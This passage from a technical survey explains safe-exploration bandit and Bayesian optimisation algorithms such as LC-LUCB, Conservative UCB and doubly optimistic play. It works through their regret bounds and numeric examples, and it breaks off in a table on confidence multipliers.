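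SEGE exploits by playing the action that is best under its current estimate, but only when the lower bound on that action's reward is at least $b$ and the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix $\Sigma$ is at least a constant times $\sqrt t$. The eigenvalue condition means that even the direction the learner knows least about has received enough data. If either condition fails, the learner explores.

Khezeli and Bitar prove that the regret grows no faster than $\sqrt T \log T$. The expected number of exploratory rounds is at most proportional to $\sqrt T$. In the other rounds, the loss is proportional to the squared error in the estimate of $\theta$, because the set of actions is an ellipsoid, which has a smoothly curved edge. This rate is better than Safe-LUCB's worst case, but the problem is also easier, because the best action earns at least $b_0$ and so cannot lie on the safety limit $b$.

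They tested SEGE in two dimensions, with a best action worth 2.4, a baseline worth 2.24 and a threshold of about 1.79. The cap on $\rho$ was 0.224, so a mixture of the baseline and a random action earned about 2.05 on average. SEGE stayed above the threshold throughout all 250 runs. CLUCB, which restricts only the total reward so far, fell below the threshold early on, but its regret grew more slowly at first because it could explore more freely.

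### A single rule with a larger bonus

*Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) presents LC-LUCB, an algorithm that needs neither a separate phase nor random actions. It is pessimistic about cost and optimistic about reward. It starts from a known safe action $x_0$ with reward $r_0$ and cost $c_0$. The slack, $\tau - c_0$, must be positive.

In each round the learner certifies every action whose estimated cost plus its uncertainty is at most $\tau$. Among these it plays the action with the highest score

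$$\hat\theta^\top x + \alpha_r\,\beta\,\|x\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$

With $\alpha_r = 1$, this would be ordinary UCB confined to the safe set. Pacchiano and colleagues instead use

$$\alpha_r = 1 + \frac{2(1-r_0)}{\tau - c_0},$$

with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The bonus is larger when the safe action is poor or lies close to the limit.

The method also requires the set of actions to be *star-convex* around $x_0$, which means that it contains every mixture of $x_0$ with any action in the set. A doctor who can prescribe a new treatment can usually prescribe part of it together with part of the standard one. The set may otherwise change from round to round, for example with each new patient.

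### Why the larger bonus works

Suppose the best safe action $x^*$ costs exactly $\tau$, and the learner's pessimistic estimate puts its cost at $\tau + w$. The learner can't play $x^*$ yet, but it can play a mixture that puts weight $g$ on $x^*$ and the rest on $x_0$. The pessimistic cost of the mixture is

$$(1-g)\,c_0 + g\,(\tau + w).$$

Setting this equal to $\tau$ gives the largest weight that the learner can certify:

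$$g = \frac{\tau - c_0}{\tau - c_0 + w} = \frac{\text{slack}}{\text{slack} + w}.$$

The mixture earns less than $x^*$ because part of it consists of $x_0$. If $x^*$ earns more than $x_0$ by a reward gap $G$, the shortfall is $(1-g)G$. Substituting for $g$ gives

$$(1-g)\,G = \frac{w}{\text{slack}+w}\,G = g\,w\cdot\frac{G}{\text{slack}}.$$

Here $gw$ is the amount by which the learner may overestimate the cost of the mixture. The shortfall in reward is therefore $G/\text{slack}$ times the uncertainty about cost, and an extra bonus of that size offsets it.

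The table shows the calculation for a reward gap of 0.5 and $w = 0.1$. The last column uses $G$ in place of $1 - r_0$, which is correct if the best action earns 1 and the safe action earns 0.5.

| Slack | Weight $g$ on the best action | Shortfall in reward | Factor $G/\text{slack}$ | Multiplier $\alpha_r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 10 | 21 |

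The bonus in the score measures uncertainty about reward, while the shortfall depends on uncertainty about cost. The bonus can still cover the shortfall because both uncertainties are measured with the same matrix $\Sigma$. The cost estimate may be too high by one confidence width, and pessimism adds another, so $gw$ is at most twice $\beta\|x\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$ for the mixture, which gives the 2 in the formula for $\alpha_r$. The 1 covers the possible error in the reward estimate. The learner does not know $G$, so it uses $1-r_0$, the largest value $G$ could have.

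With this bonus, the mixture scores at least as high as the true reward of $x^*$, and the action the learner picks scores at least as high as the mixture. If that action earns less than $x^*$, it must have had a large bonus, so the learner gained information about both reward and cost by trying it. As $w$ shrinks, the learner can certify mixtures closer to $x^*$. With a slack of 0.2, reducing $w$ from 0.1 to 0.02 raises $g$ from 0.67 to 0.91. SOOPER's expansion bonus also has to grow as the best policy's safety margin shrinks, though its formula is much looser.

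Pacchiano and colleagues state the condition for any pair of multipliers $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_c$, both at least 1, where $\alpha_c$ multiplies the confidence width for cost:

$$(1+\alpha_c)(1-r_0) \le (\tau-c_0)(\alpha_r-1).$$

Choosing $\alpha_c = 1$ gives the formula for $\alpha_r$ above. Extra pessimism about cost thus requires extra optimism about reward. With several cost limits, the smallest slack replaces $\tau - c_0$.

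### What the slack costs

Pacchiano and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the regret of LC-LUCB is at most

$$R_T \le \alpha_r\,\beta_T\sqrt{2Td\,\log(1+TL^2/\lambda)},$$

where $L$ limits the length of an action. (The proof seems to need $\alpha_r + 1$ in place of $\alpha_r$, which at most doubles the bound.) Apart from logarithms, the regret grows as $\big(1 + \frac{1-r_0}{\tau-c_0}\big)d\sqrt T$. It keeps the $\sqrt T$ rate even when the best action lies on the limit, the case in which Safe-LUCB guarantees only $T^{2/3}$.

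The bound is still weak when the slack is small. In an example with two dimensions, noise of 0.1, a safe action worth 0.5, a failure probability of 0.05, and other constants equal to 1, the bound over a million rounds is about 70,000 for a slack of 0.2 and about 247,000 for a slack of 0.05. A learner that always played the safe action would lose at most 500,000. Over 100,000 rounds with a slack of 0.05, the bound is about 69,000, which is more than the 50,000 that this learner could lose.

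The improvement does not automatically extend to Safe-LUCB's original problem, where the cost of $x$ is $\theta^\top Bx$, the loss of a different action, $Bx$. By trying $x$, the learner learns about its loss but may learn little about its cost, so a bonus for uncertainty about one may not cover uncertainty about the other. Pacchiano and colleagues say their rate carries over only in special cases, such as when $B$ is the identity matrix and the action sets are convex.

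In simulations, LC-LUCB had lower regret than Safe-LTS, a method that plays the best certified action for a randomly drawn, plausible $\theta$. This held in a test with ten dimensions and limits of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and in another with random problems in five and ten dimensions. Learning took longer with tighter limits, as the theory predicts. The simulations do not show whether the full theoretical bonus is necessary, because Safe-LTS also differs from LC-LUCB in how it chooses actions.

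Could a cleverer algorithm avoid paying for a small slack? Pacchiano and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any algorithm and a long enough run, there is a problem on which the regret is at least as large as each of these two terms:

$$\frac{d\sqrt T}{8e^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1-r_0}{21\cdot\text{slack}^2}.$$

The left-hand term applies to linear bandits without a safety limit. The safety limit adds the other term, which quadruples when the slack is halved. With a safe action worth 0.5 and a slack of 0.01, this second term is about 238. The theorem then requires at least about 220,000 rounds, and at that length the left-hand term is only about 16 in two dimensions.

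The slack is squared because it limits how large a change the learner can produce in the noisy readings. While the learner knows little about an unfamiliar action, it can add only a small amount of it to the safe one, roughly in proportion to the slack. The readings then change by an equally small amount, but the noise stays the same. Detecting a change a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many readings, and during that time the learner earns little more than it would from the safe action alone.

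No method can avoid this added regret on every problem. If the slack is as small as $1/\sqrt T$ and the safe action earns at most 0.5, regret must grow in proportion to $T$ in the worst case. For a fixed slack, however, the safety term in the lower bound stays constant as $T$ grows, so the bound does not show that the regret due to safety must keep increasing. In the upper bound, the reciprocal of the slack multiplies $\sqrt T$. For a slack of 0.01 and a million rounds, the lower bound is 238, while the upper bound exceeds a million and so guarantees nothing. Pacchiano and colleagues leave open whether the lower bound's dependence on the squared slack is the best possible.

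Both the bonus and the bounds assume that the learner knows $r_0$ and $c_0$. If it doesn't, it can estimate them by repeating the safe action at the start. This adds regret proportional to a logarithm times the larger of $(1-r_0)/(\tau-c_0)^2$ and $1/(1-r_0)$.

### Monotone problems: a setting for caution

Many nonlinear problems still have a setting that makes every action more or less risky. For example, a doctor can lower the dose, and an engineer can run a robot more slowly. Losalka and Scarlett (2023), in *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, split an action into such a setting $v$, between 0 and 1, and everything else, $x$. They assume that the unknown function never falls as $v$ rises, and that $v = 0$ is safe for every $x$. The function can vary with $x$ in any way the kernel permits.

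These assumptions make every safe action reachable. If a dose is safe for a 70-year-old patient, so is every lower dose for that patient. The learner can therefore start at zero for any patient and work upwards without crossing an unsafe region. Unsafe regions can stop SafeOpt, but here the learner can go around them by lowering $v$ to zero, changing $x$, and raising $v$ again.

The learner also doesn't need a list of expanders. In the 2023 paper, the same function is both the objective and the constraint, so the learner tries to get as close to the limit as possible without exceeding it. The algorithm, M-SafeUCB, works as follows.

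1. For each $x$, it finds the highest $v$ at which the upper confidence bound equals the limit.
2. Among these actions, all of them on the edge of the certified set, it tries the one with the largest standard deviation.

When the learner tries a point on the edge, it seeks a high value and helps move the edge outwards, so task exploration and safety exploration coincide. With high probability every trial is safe, and the learner's error about the location of the safe boundary, measured in function values, shrinks roughly as $\gamma_T/\sqrt T$, where $\gamma_T$ is the maximum information gain. Unlike SafeOpt's guarantee, this one does not depend on the number of reachable options. Losalka and Scarlett define regret as the distance below the limit, summed over all trials. A learner could keep this regret small by working on a single $x$, so they also require it to find the boundary for every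 $x$.

One of their tests simulated a drug whose toxicity rises with both dose and age. M-SafeUCB found the highest tolerable dose at every age almost exactly, without trying an unsafe one. SafeOpt and a method that always tries the most uncertain safe option were also safe and found the boundary about as well. M-SafeUCB tended to have the lowest regret, but SafeOpt came close in several tests when it had a good estimate of the Lipschitz constant. SafeOpt needed much more computing time because it searches for expanders. The benefit therefore comes largely from the problem being monotone, which makes it easier for the other methods too.

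Exploring for safety and exploring for the task no longer coincide when the objective and the cost are different functions. For example, a higher dose may be more toxic without being more effective. *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints* (Losalka and Scarlett, 2024) covers this case, assuming that the cost, but not necessarily the objective, rises with $v$. Mapping the whole safe boundary before optimising, as StageOpt would, could take many trials of poor actions. The paper's algorithm, M-SafeOpt, permanently discards any $x$ that cannot contain the best action, and for the remaining $x$ it raises $v$ only where a better action might lie. Losalka and Scarlett prove that its average regret per round tends to zero, which earlier work had not shown for general kernels.

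The proof also assumes that the objective rises by at most $L_f$ per unit of $v$ and that the cost rises by at least $L'_c$. If the learner's estimate of the cost may be off by 0.1 and $L'_c = 0.2$, the learner may stop 0.5 short of the highest safe setting. With $L_f = 1$, that loses up to 0.5 in reward. In general, an error of $e$ in the cost can lose up to $e\,L_f/L'_c$ in reward. Losalka and Scarlett argue that some assumptions of this kind are unavoidable, because it is hard to tell where a cost curve crosses the limit when the curve is nearly flat there.

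The ratio $L_f/L'_c$ generalises the linear factor $G/\text{slack}$. Reward rises by $G$ and cost rises by the slack along the line from the safe action to the best one, so the two ratios are equal. Both measure how much reward the learner may forgo for each unit of uncertainty about cost.

### Limits on the cost that actually occurs

The methods so far restrict the *expected* cost of an action. If noise is symmetric and the expected cost equals the limit, the actual cost exceeds the limit half the time. This is harmless when the noise is only measurement error, but not when it represents real differences in how patients respond.

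Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, published in August 2026, restrict the realised cost instead. In each round the learner sees a description $X$ of the situation, such as a patient's test results, and chooses a dose $a$ between 0 and 1. The reward and cost are

$$q(a)\,(\theta^\top X + \text{noise}) \quad\text{and}\quad q(a)\,(\omega^\top X + \text{noise}),$$

where $q$ is a known curve that rises from 0 to 1. A larger dose therefore increases the random variation as well as the average effect. The realised cost stays within the limit with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

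$$q(a)\left(\omega^\top X + \kappa\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\right) \le \tau,$$

where $\kappa$ limits the noise in the cost.

Suppose a full dose has an expected cost of 0.5, the limit is also 0.5, $\kappa = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.01$. A limit on expected cost would allow the full dose. The condition for realised cost gives $q(a) \le 0.5/(0.5+0.61)$, or about 0.45, so the patient receives less than half the effect. This reduction remains even if the learner knows $\omega$ exactly, because exploration cannot remove the variation between patients.

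The algorithm replaces $\omega^\top X$ with a pessimistic estimate and finds the highest dose that still meets the condition. It gives that dose if an optimistic estimate of the reward is positive, and no treatment otherwise. It doesn't need to be given a separate safe action, because a dose of zero has zero cost. It can also start with a positive dose, calculated from the worst cost the assumptions allow. In the example, if that cost is 1, the learner starts at $q(a) = 0.31$ and can move towards 0.45 as it learns.

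Up to logarithmic factors, the regret grows as $(1 + K/\tau)\,d\sqrt T$, where $K$ is the largest reward that the assumptions allow. The ratio of reward gap to slack appears again here, because a dose of zero has a slack of $\tau$ and a reward gap of at most $K$. Regret is measured against the best policy that obeys the same limit on realised cost, so a stricter $\delta$ does not increase the bound, although it reduces the reward that any safe policy can earn.

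The algorithm also explores for safety without an enlarged bonus, but only because the model assumes that noise shrinks with the dose. Dividing a reading by $q(a)$ then gives $\omega^\top X$ plus noise of the same size at every dose, so a tiny dose is as informative as a full one. This would not hold if part of the noise came from the measuring instrument, since the effect of a tiny dose would then be too small to detect.

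Dragazis and Pacchiano compared their algorithm with one that limits only expected cost, using ten values of $\tau$ between 0.1 and 1. The realised cost exceeded the limit in 0.02 per cent of rounds with their algorithm and in 13 to 24 per cent with the other, which was not designed to control realised cost. They also ran their algorithm on battery data, with current as the dose, voltage change as the reward and temperature as the cost. They fitted a linear model to part of the data and treated it as the true relationship, so the test does not show how well the algorithm works when the real relationship is not linear.

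### Why arbitrary functions are different

The derivation of the enlarged bonus starts from a mixture of the safe action and the best one, whose reward and cost vary linearly between those of the two actions. With arbitrary reward and cost functions, such a mixture may not exist, or it may be dangerous even if both actions are safe. For example, two drugs that are harmless alone can be harmful together. The learner then has no guaranteed route from the safe action to the best one and may have to try options that earn less than either.

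If the options are unrelated, the problem has no solution. Pacchiano and colleagues point out that repeating a safe option then reveals nothing about the cost of any other, so the learner can find out whether an option is safe only by trying it. Limiting the average cost of a random choice between options would make the problem solvable, but the learner would sometimes play an unsafe option.

Functions modelled by a GP lie in between, since neighbouring options are related but need not lie on a line. A larger reward bonus can fail here because uncertainty about reward no longer tracks uncertainty about safety. In the four-option example, the learner has to try C to find out whether D is safe. Suppose earlier tests had measured $f$ at C exactly, while $s$ at C was as uncertain as before. C's bonus for uncertainty about reward would then be zero, and multiplying it by 6, 21 or any other number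 would leave it at zero. The learner would never choose C, because A is known to be better.

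## Safety as a budget, and methods that tolerate some violations

A learner that can tolerate an occasional unsafe trial may test a doubtful option directly instead of first testing similar options to establish that it is safe. This removes the need for separate safety exploration, but the total damage must still be limited.

### Paying for exploration out of savings

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can never afford to fall more than 10 per cent below its current revenue. The current website is the default option, with mean reward $\mu_0$, and $\alpha$ is the permitted loss. If $\mu_{x_i}$ is the mean reward of the option played in round $i$, then after every round $t$ the learner must satisfy

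$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} \mu_{x_i} \ge (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t.$$

The left side minus the right side is the learner's budget. Each time the learner plays the default, the budget grows by $\alpha\mu_0$. Each time it plays another option $x$, the budget changes by $\mu_x - (1-\alpha)\mu_0$.

With a default reward of 0.5 and a permitted loss of 10 per cent, each default play adds 0.05 to the budget. A trial that earns nothing uses 0.45, which takes nine default plays to build up, so the learner can first explore in round 10. Trying an option worth 0.4 uses only 0.05, while trying one worth 0.6 adds 0.15, three times as much as the default.

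The learner does not know these values, so the algorithm, Conservative UCB, uses lower confidence bounds. In each round, the learner finds the option with the highest upper bound and calculates the lowest plausible budget after playing it. If that budget is at least zero, the learner plays the option. Otherwise, it plays the default. An untried option counts as worth zero. As the bounds tighten, the learner also revalues its past trials and adds back to the budget some of the value it had not counted before.

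This caution can sacrifice a lot of reward even when the alternative is better than the default. Suppose there is one alternative, worth 0.6, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the failure probability is 0.05, and the estimate always matches the true value. With the simpler of the two confidence widths that Wu and colleagues offer, the learner has to play the default nearly 1,500 times. By then it has tried the alternative about 630 times, and each further trial of the alternative raises the pessimistic budget. Each default play earns 0.1 less than the alternative would, for a total loss of almost 150. The learner already knows the default's value, so these plays only build up the budget, which replaces safety exploration as the third use of a trial.

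Saving can still lose much less reward than expansion. In the four-option example, suppose that reward is the only thing at stake and that A, worth 1.0, is the default. With $\alpha = 0.1$, each play of A adds 0.1 to the budget. D's lower bound on $f$ is −0.3, so a trial of D could reduce the budget by 1.2, which twelve plays of A would cover. Those twelve plays lose no reward relative to the default. GoOSE needed 20 trials of C before it could try D, and lost about 16 in reward.

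For $K$ alternatives and $T$ rounds, Wu and colleagues prove that regret is at most of the order

$$\sqrt{TKL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0},$$

where $L$ is a logarithmic factor. The first term is the regret of ordinary UCB. The second is the price of the constraint, and it hardly grows with the length of the run. A simpler method, BudgetFirst, plays the default at the start until it has saved enough to cover the most that UCB could lose in the whole run. Its guarantee is worse by a factor of $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, which is 20 in the example.

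They also show that, if the run is long enough, any algorithm that meets the constraint has regret of at least about $K/(51\,\alpha\mu_0)$ on some problem. Some added regret is therefore unavoidable, but the constants in the two bounds are far apart. With four alternatives and the numbers above, the lower bound is only about 1.6.

The lower bound holds even if only the final total has to satisfy the constraint. Checking the budget in every round therefore does not worsen the best possible worst-case rate, though it slows early exploration. In simulations with a default worth 0.5 and alternatives worth 0.6 and 0.4, an algorithm that only had to meet the constraint at the end had very low regret but broke the constraint early. Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as unconstrained UCB.

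*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) applies the same idea to linear rewards that vary with the situation, such as which visitor is on the website. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) reports that simple changes to the budget check and to the choice of option can improve performance significantly. Building up the budget is harder in reinforcement learning. According to *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), switching to the baseline policy may not add to the budget immediately, because the policy's reward depends on the state in which it takes over.

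### Keeping up with a baseline when rewards change

Conservative UCB assumes that each option's mean reward stays the same, but in an adversarial bandit, rewards may change arbitrarily from round to round. Wu and colleagues adapt their rule to this case, but the term that the constraint adds to their regret bound then grows with $1/(\alpha\mu_0)^2$, which is 400 instead of 20 in the example. They leave open whether a better algorithm or analysis could avoid the increase.

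*Prudent-Banker* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) sets a stricter target, allowing the learner's expected loss over the whole run to exceed the baseline's by only a constant, not by 10 per cent. It cites a 2015 result by Lattimore that rules this out for a baseline that always plays the same option. To stay that close to such a baseline, a learner would have to play the same option almost all the time. It could then miss that another option had become better, and its regret against the best option could grow in proportion to $T$. The paper therefore requires a baseline that picks every option with probability at least $\delta$, so that following the baseline also provides some exploration.

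At first, their algorithm uses its own policy with a small probability and otherwise follows the baseline. Once there is enough evidence that the baseline is worse, the algorithm doubles that probability and starts a new phase. In phase $k$, the learner can fall at most $2^{k-1}$ behind the baseline in expectation, and the phase ends only when the learner has gained at least that much. After three completed phases, it is ahead by at least $1 + 2 + 4 = 7$. It can lose at most 8 in the fourth, which would leave it at most 1 behind. The learner again draws on a surplus, but here the surplus comes from outperforming the baseline.

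Without delays in feedback, the regret against the best option grows as $\sqrt{T/\delta}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Müller and others had already proved that no algorithm with the same baseline guarantee can improve on this rate. With delays, some of the evidence against the baseline is missing, so the algorithm requires a larger gap before it starts a new phase. If the delays add up to $D$ rounds, this adds a term of order $\sqrt{D/\delta}$ to the regret, and Hu and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for that term. The permitted shortfall against the baseline then grows with the logarithm of $D$.

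For 100 options, 50,000 rounds and $\delta = 0.001$, leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret rate is about 2,200 without a baseline guarantee and about 7,100 with one. The previous upper bound, which grew as $\sqrt T/\delta$, gives about 224,000, more than the number of rounds. Staying close to the baseline adds no regret if the baseline chooses uniformly at random, but adds more as the baseline concentrates on trusted options.

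Hu and colleagues simulated this case with a baseline that put 90 per cent probability on the option that turned out best over the run. The algorithm's loss stayed within a bounded distance of the baseline's, with and without delays. Conservative UCB came slightly closer to the best option, but only because it had that option as its default. The test confirms the safety guarantee but shows little about how the algorithm would perform with a mediocre baseline. A baseline that regularly picks every option is also acceptable only if the user can tolerate trying them all.

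### Trying whatever might be both safe and best

A budget lets gains in one round offset losses in another. This is reasonable for a company's revenue, but Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022) argue in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* that it is wrong for patients. Suppose one drug has a reward of 0.5 and no risk, while another has a reward of 1 but always causes harm. If the rule allows harm in 10 per cent of 1,000 patients, the plan with the highest reward gives the harmful drug to 100 of them, who are not helped by the safety of the other 900.

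They therefore charge the learner separately for each round. If $f(x)$ is an option's mean reward, $c(x)$ its mean risk, $\tau$ the limit on risk, and $x^*$ the best safe option, the regret is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\{f(x^*) - f(x_t),\ c(x_t) - \tau\}.$$

Violations can still occur, but neither a high reward nor a very safe earlier round can offset them.

Their algorithm is *doubly optimistic*. It permits any option whose lower confidence bound on risk is at most $\tau$, and plays the permitted option with the highest upper bound on reward. It excludes an option only once that option is almost certainly unsafe, rather than requiring near-certain safety first as SafeOpt does. The learner needs no safe seed or expanders, because it learns directly whether a promising option is safe by trying it.

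In the four-option example, D's upper bound on $s$ is 1.5 and its upper bound on $f$ is the highest, so the learner tries D immediately and never needs C. Under the model, D has a 16 per cent chance of being unsafe, and the expected violation is about 0.04 per trial. If D is worth 2 but unsafe, the learner keeps choosing it until its upper bound on $s$ falls below zero. With $\beta = 2$, a noise variance of 0.25 and readings that match the true values, this takes 31 trials if $s$ at D is −0.2, and 7 if it is −0.5. The violations add up to 6.2 in the first case and 3.5 in the second, because a barely unsafe option can take much longer to detect than a clearly unsafe one.

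The general bound has the same pattern. Suppose each trial either causes a side effect or does not. The expected number of plays of an option with risk $p > \tau$ is then at most about

$$\frac{\ln T}{d(p\,\|\,\tau)}, \qquad d(p\,\|\,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

plus terms that grow more slowly. The divergence $d$ measures how easy it is to tell the two probabilities apart. If the option's reward is also lower than that of the best safe option, the learner can rule it out on either ground, so the larger of the two divergences applies. Chen and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the sum of the divergences in place of the larger one, so their main term is at most twice the best possible.

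In one simulation, the only unsafe option had a risk of 0.6 against a limit of 0.5, and the same reward as the best safe option. Over 50,000 rounds, the formula gives about 540 unsafe plays, and the algorithm made about 550. Two earlier methods made at least 8,000, but they limit the average risk of a random choice between options, which is a different problem.

Another simulation used response and infection rates from a trial of an arthritis drug. With the limit on infections at 21 per cent, the best safe dose was 75 mg. The 25 mg dose had an infection rate of 25.9 per cent, not far above the limit, but it was also clearly less effective. Ruling it out on infections alone would take about $146\ln T$ plays, whereas its low effectiveness rules it out after about $29\ln T$. The main term in the bound for all unsafe doses together is $81\ln T$, or about 880 over 50,000 simulated patients, and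 the results stayed within the bounds. But a real trial may have only 300 patients, and the same term is then about 460, which is more than the number of patients, so the bound is uninformative.

Chen and colleagues also tried versions that use Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible reward for each option from the learner's model and plays the option with the highest draw. These did better in the simulations, but drawing the risks the same way fails. If the best safe option lies exactly on the limit, about half the draws for its risk exceed the limit, no matter how much data the learner has. The learner would keep rejecting the best option, and its regret would grow in proportion to $T$. Their best version therefore still uses an optimistic bound for risk.

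### Limits that no learner can locate exactly

A learner choosing from a finite list eventually identifies the unsafe options, but with continuous doses there is always another dose slightly closer to the limit. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits*, show that this makes some loss unavoidable. Suppose the reward equals the dose $x$, between 0 and 1, and the toxicity $ax$ must not exceed 0.25. The learner knows only that $a$ is either 0.495 or 0.505, so the highest safe dose is about 0.505 or 0.495, respectively. If it always gives 0.5, it loses about 0.005 of reward per round in the first case and exceeds the limit by 0.0025 in the second. Even 10,000 readings at that dose can't reliably distinguish the two cases, because the toxicity differs by only 0.005 between them, while the average reading has a standard error of 0.01 if the noise has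 a standard deviation of 1.

For every algorithm there is a problem on which either the total shortfall in reward or the total violation grows at least as fast as $\sqrt T$. This holds even when every other candidate for the best option is clearly worse or clearly unsafe. For a cautious method such as LC-LUCB, the shortfall in reward grows at least this fast. Under a mild condition on the constraints that meet at the best action, the doubly optimistic algorithm's shortfall grows only as $\log^2 T$, but its total violation grows roughly as $\sqrt T$. If only the excess above a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ counts, its total violation also grows as $\log^2 T$, so most violations in a long run are tiny.

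Their simulation had a two-dimensional action, an unknown limit of 0.5 on one component, and a best safe action worth 2 per round. Over 10,000 rounds, the doubly optimistic method lost almost no reward, but its violations added up to about 800. They averaged 0.08 per round, or 16 per cent of the limit, which would matter in some applications. After about 5,000 rounds, the method rarely exceeded the limit by more than 0.05. The cautious method Safe-LTS had no violations but lost more than 7,000 in reward, over a third of what the best safe action would have earned.

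Chen and colleagues offer two reasons for accepting small violations. The body's response to a drug usually changes gradually, so a dose just above the limit has almost the same effect as one just below it. The limit also applies to an average, so some patients would have harmful side effects even if the learner never exceeded it. Neither reason applies to a sharp threshold, such as the load at which a cable snaps. A practical drawback of the method is that the computation in each round grows exponentially with the number of unknown constraints.

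### Ruling an option out as unsafe or as inferior

If only the final answer has to be safe, as in PESC, the learner does not need to limit violations during the search. It can focus on ruling out wrong options in as few trials as possible. To rule out an option, it only needs to learn that the option is unsafe or that it is not good enough, not both.

*Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2022) presents BESIDE, an algorithm based on this principle. It works in rounds and halves its permitted error $\varepsilon$ each round. In each round it first runs trials to learn about safety, then estimates how far each option lies from the safety limit, and finally runs trials to compare rewards. It runs few safety trials on options already shown to be clearly safe, unsafe or inferior.

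For unrelated options with one constraint, the number of trials that an option needs is roughly

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{(|s| + v + g + \varepsilon)^2}}_{\text{safety}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{(v + g + \varepsilon)^2}}_{\text{reward}},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here $|s|$ is the option's distance from the safety limit, $v$ is the size of its violation (zero if it is safe), and $g$ is its shortfall in reward against the best option that is safe by a margin of at least $\varepsilon$.

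Suppose the best safe option is comfortably within the safety limit. A second option is worth only 0.01 less but violates the limit by 0.5. Showing that it is inferior would take on the order of $1/0.01^2$, or 10,000 trials, while showing that it is unsafe takes about four. A third option violates the limit by only 0.01 but is worth 0.5 less, so comparing rewards rules it out in far fewer trials than testing its safety. BESIDE rules out each option with whichever test needs fewer trials, so it never has to resolve the gaps of 0.01.

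The two kinds of effort still depend on each other. The learner can dismiss an option as inferior only by comparing it with a better option known to be safe. If the best option is safe by a margin of just 0.01, the learner must either use many trials to certify it or find another way to eliminate the other options. BESIDE therefore tightens both tolerances together, whereas StageOpt finishes one task first.

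With high probability, the returned option is within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe reward and exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$. Like PESC, BESIDE suits simulations and prototypes. *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2021) studies the harder task of finding the best safe option while keeping every trial safe, for linear and monotone problems.

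### Losses that the learner cannot make up

Budgets work only if the possible loss from one trial is limited. In the website example, a trial that might lose 1,000 would require about 20,000 default plays, and if the possible loss has no limit, no amount of saving is enough. A doubly optimistic learner is even worse off, because it may try the dangerous option in the first round.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies this case. In each round, the learner sees an input $x$ and either abstains, which always earns 0, or commits to an existing policy. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy is beneficial at the origin, which stands for familiar situations, and its reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. When the learner abstains, it doesn't find out what committing would have earned.

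Liaw and Plaut prove that caution is necessary when the inputs have an infinite average distance from the origin. There is then a reward function for which any algorithm that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret. They also prove that in some problems no algorithm, however cautious, can keep its average regret close to zero. Suppose, for example, that a run has 1,000 rounds, every input lies at a distance of 1,000, and $L = 1$. Committing might either earn 1 or lose 999 in every round. A single commitment could therefore lose 999, while abstaining throughout could forgo 1,000. The sensible choice in such problems is to abstain in every round.

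Their algorithm therefore explores only near familiar inputs. It defines a trusted region of radius $\ln T$ around the origin and divides it into small cells. The learner always abstains outside the region, and inside it commits unless the upper confidence bound for that cell's reward is negative. For 10,000 rounds the radius is 9.2, so with $L = 1$ and one-dimensional inputs, a single commitment can lose at most about 9.3. Within the region, the learner still finds out what is harmful by trying it, as a doubly optimistic learner does. Staying near familiar inputs limits the damage, so the learner doesn't need to build up a budget before exploring.

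For inputs with $n$ dimensions, regret is at most of the order

$$(L+\sigma^2)\,T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1} + T\cdot P(\|x\| \ge \ln T),$$

where $\sigma$ limits the noise. The first term is the cost of learning inside the region, and the second is the reward forgone by abstaining outside it. For any fixed distribution of inputs, the average regret per round tends to zero, but very slowly. With one dimension and $L + \sigma^2 = 1$, the first term falls below $T$ only after about 25 million rounds. Until then, the formula promises no more than abstaining in every round would.

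The model also requires an action that is always harmless. A surgical robot can decline to begin an operation, but a car in fast traffic may have no such action. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that a loss in their model is irreparable only for a fixed run length, because any finite loss becomes negligible over a long enough run. The trusted region grows with $T$ for the same reason, so a learner with a longer run accepts larger single losses. That is hard to justify when the loss is a death, which no amount of later reward offsets.

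## What happens to the trade-off when the safety model is wrong

A learner's safety comes from the confidence bounds on $s$, which determine the options it may try. The acquisition function only picks among those options, so SafeOpt, StageOpt and ISE-BO are all unsafe if the bounds are too narrow. Widening the bounds to guard against a wrong model leaves the learner with fewer permitted options and makes each new one harder to certify, which limits how far the safe set can grow.

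### The four options with more or less caution

The table shows how the multiplier $\beta$ changes the four-option example. The correlation between $s$ at C and at D is again 0.9, the noise variance is 0.25, and the readings match the estimates. The last column gives the model's probability that an option is unsafe when its lower bound is zero.

| $\beta$ | Certified at the start | Trials of C needed to certify D | Risk at the threshold |
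|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 0 | 16% |
| 1.5 | A, B, C | 4 | 7% |
| 2 | A, B, C | 20 | 2.3% |
| 2.2 | A, B, C | 75 | 1.4% |
| 3 | A, B | not possible | 0.1% |

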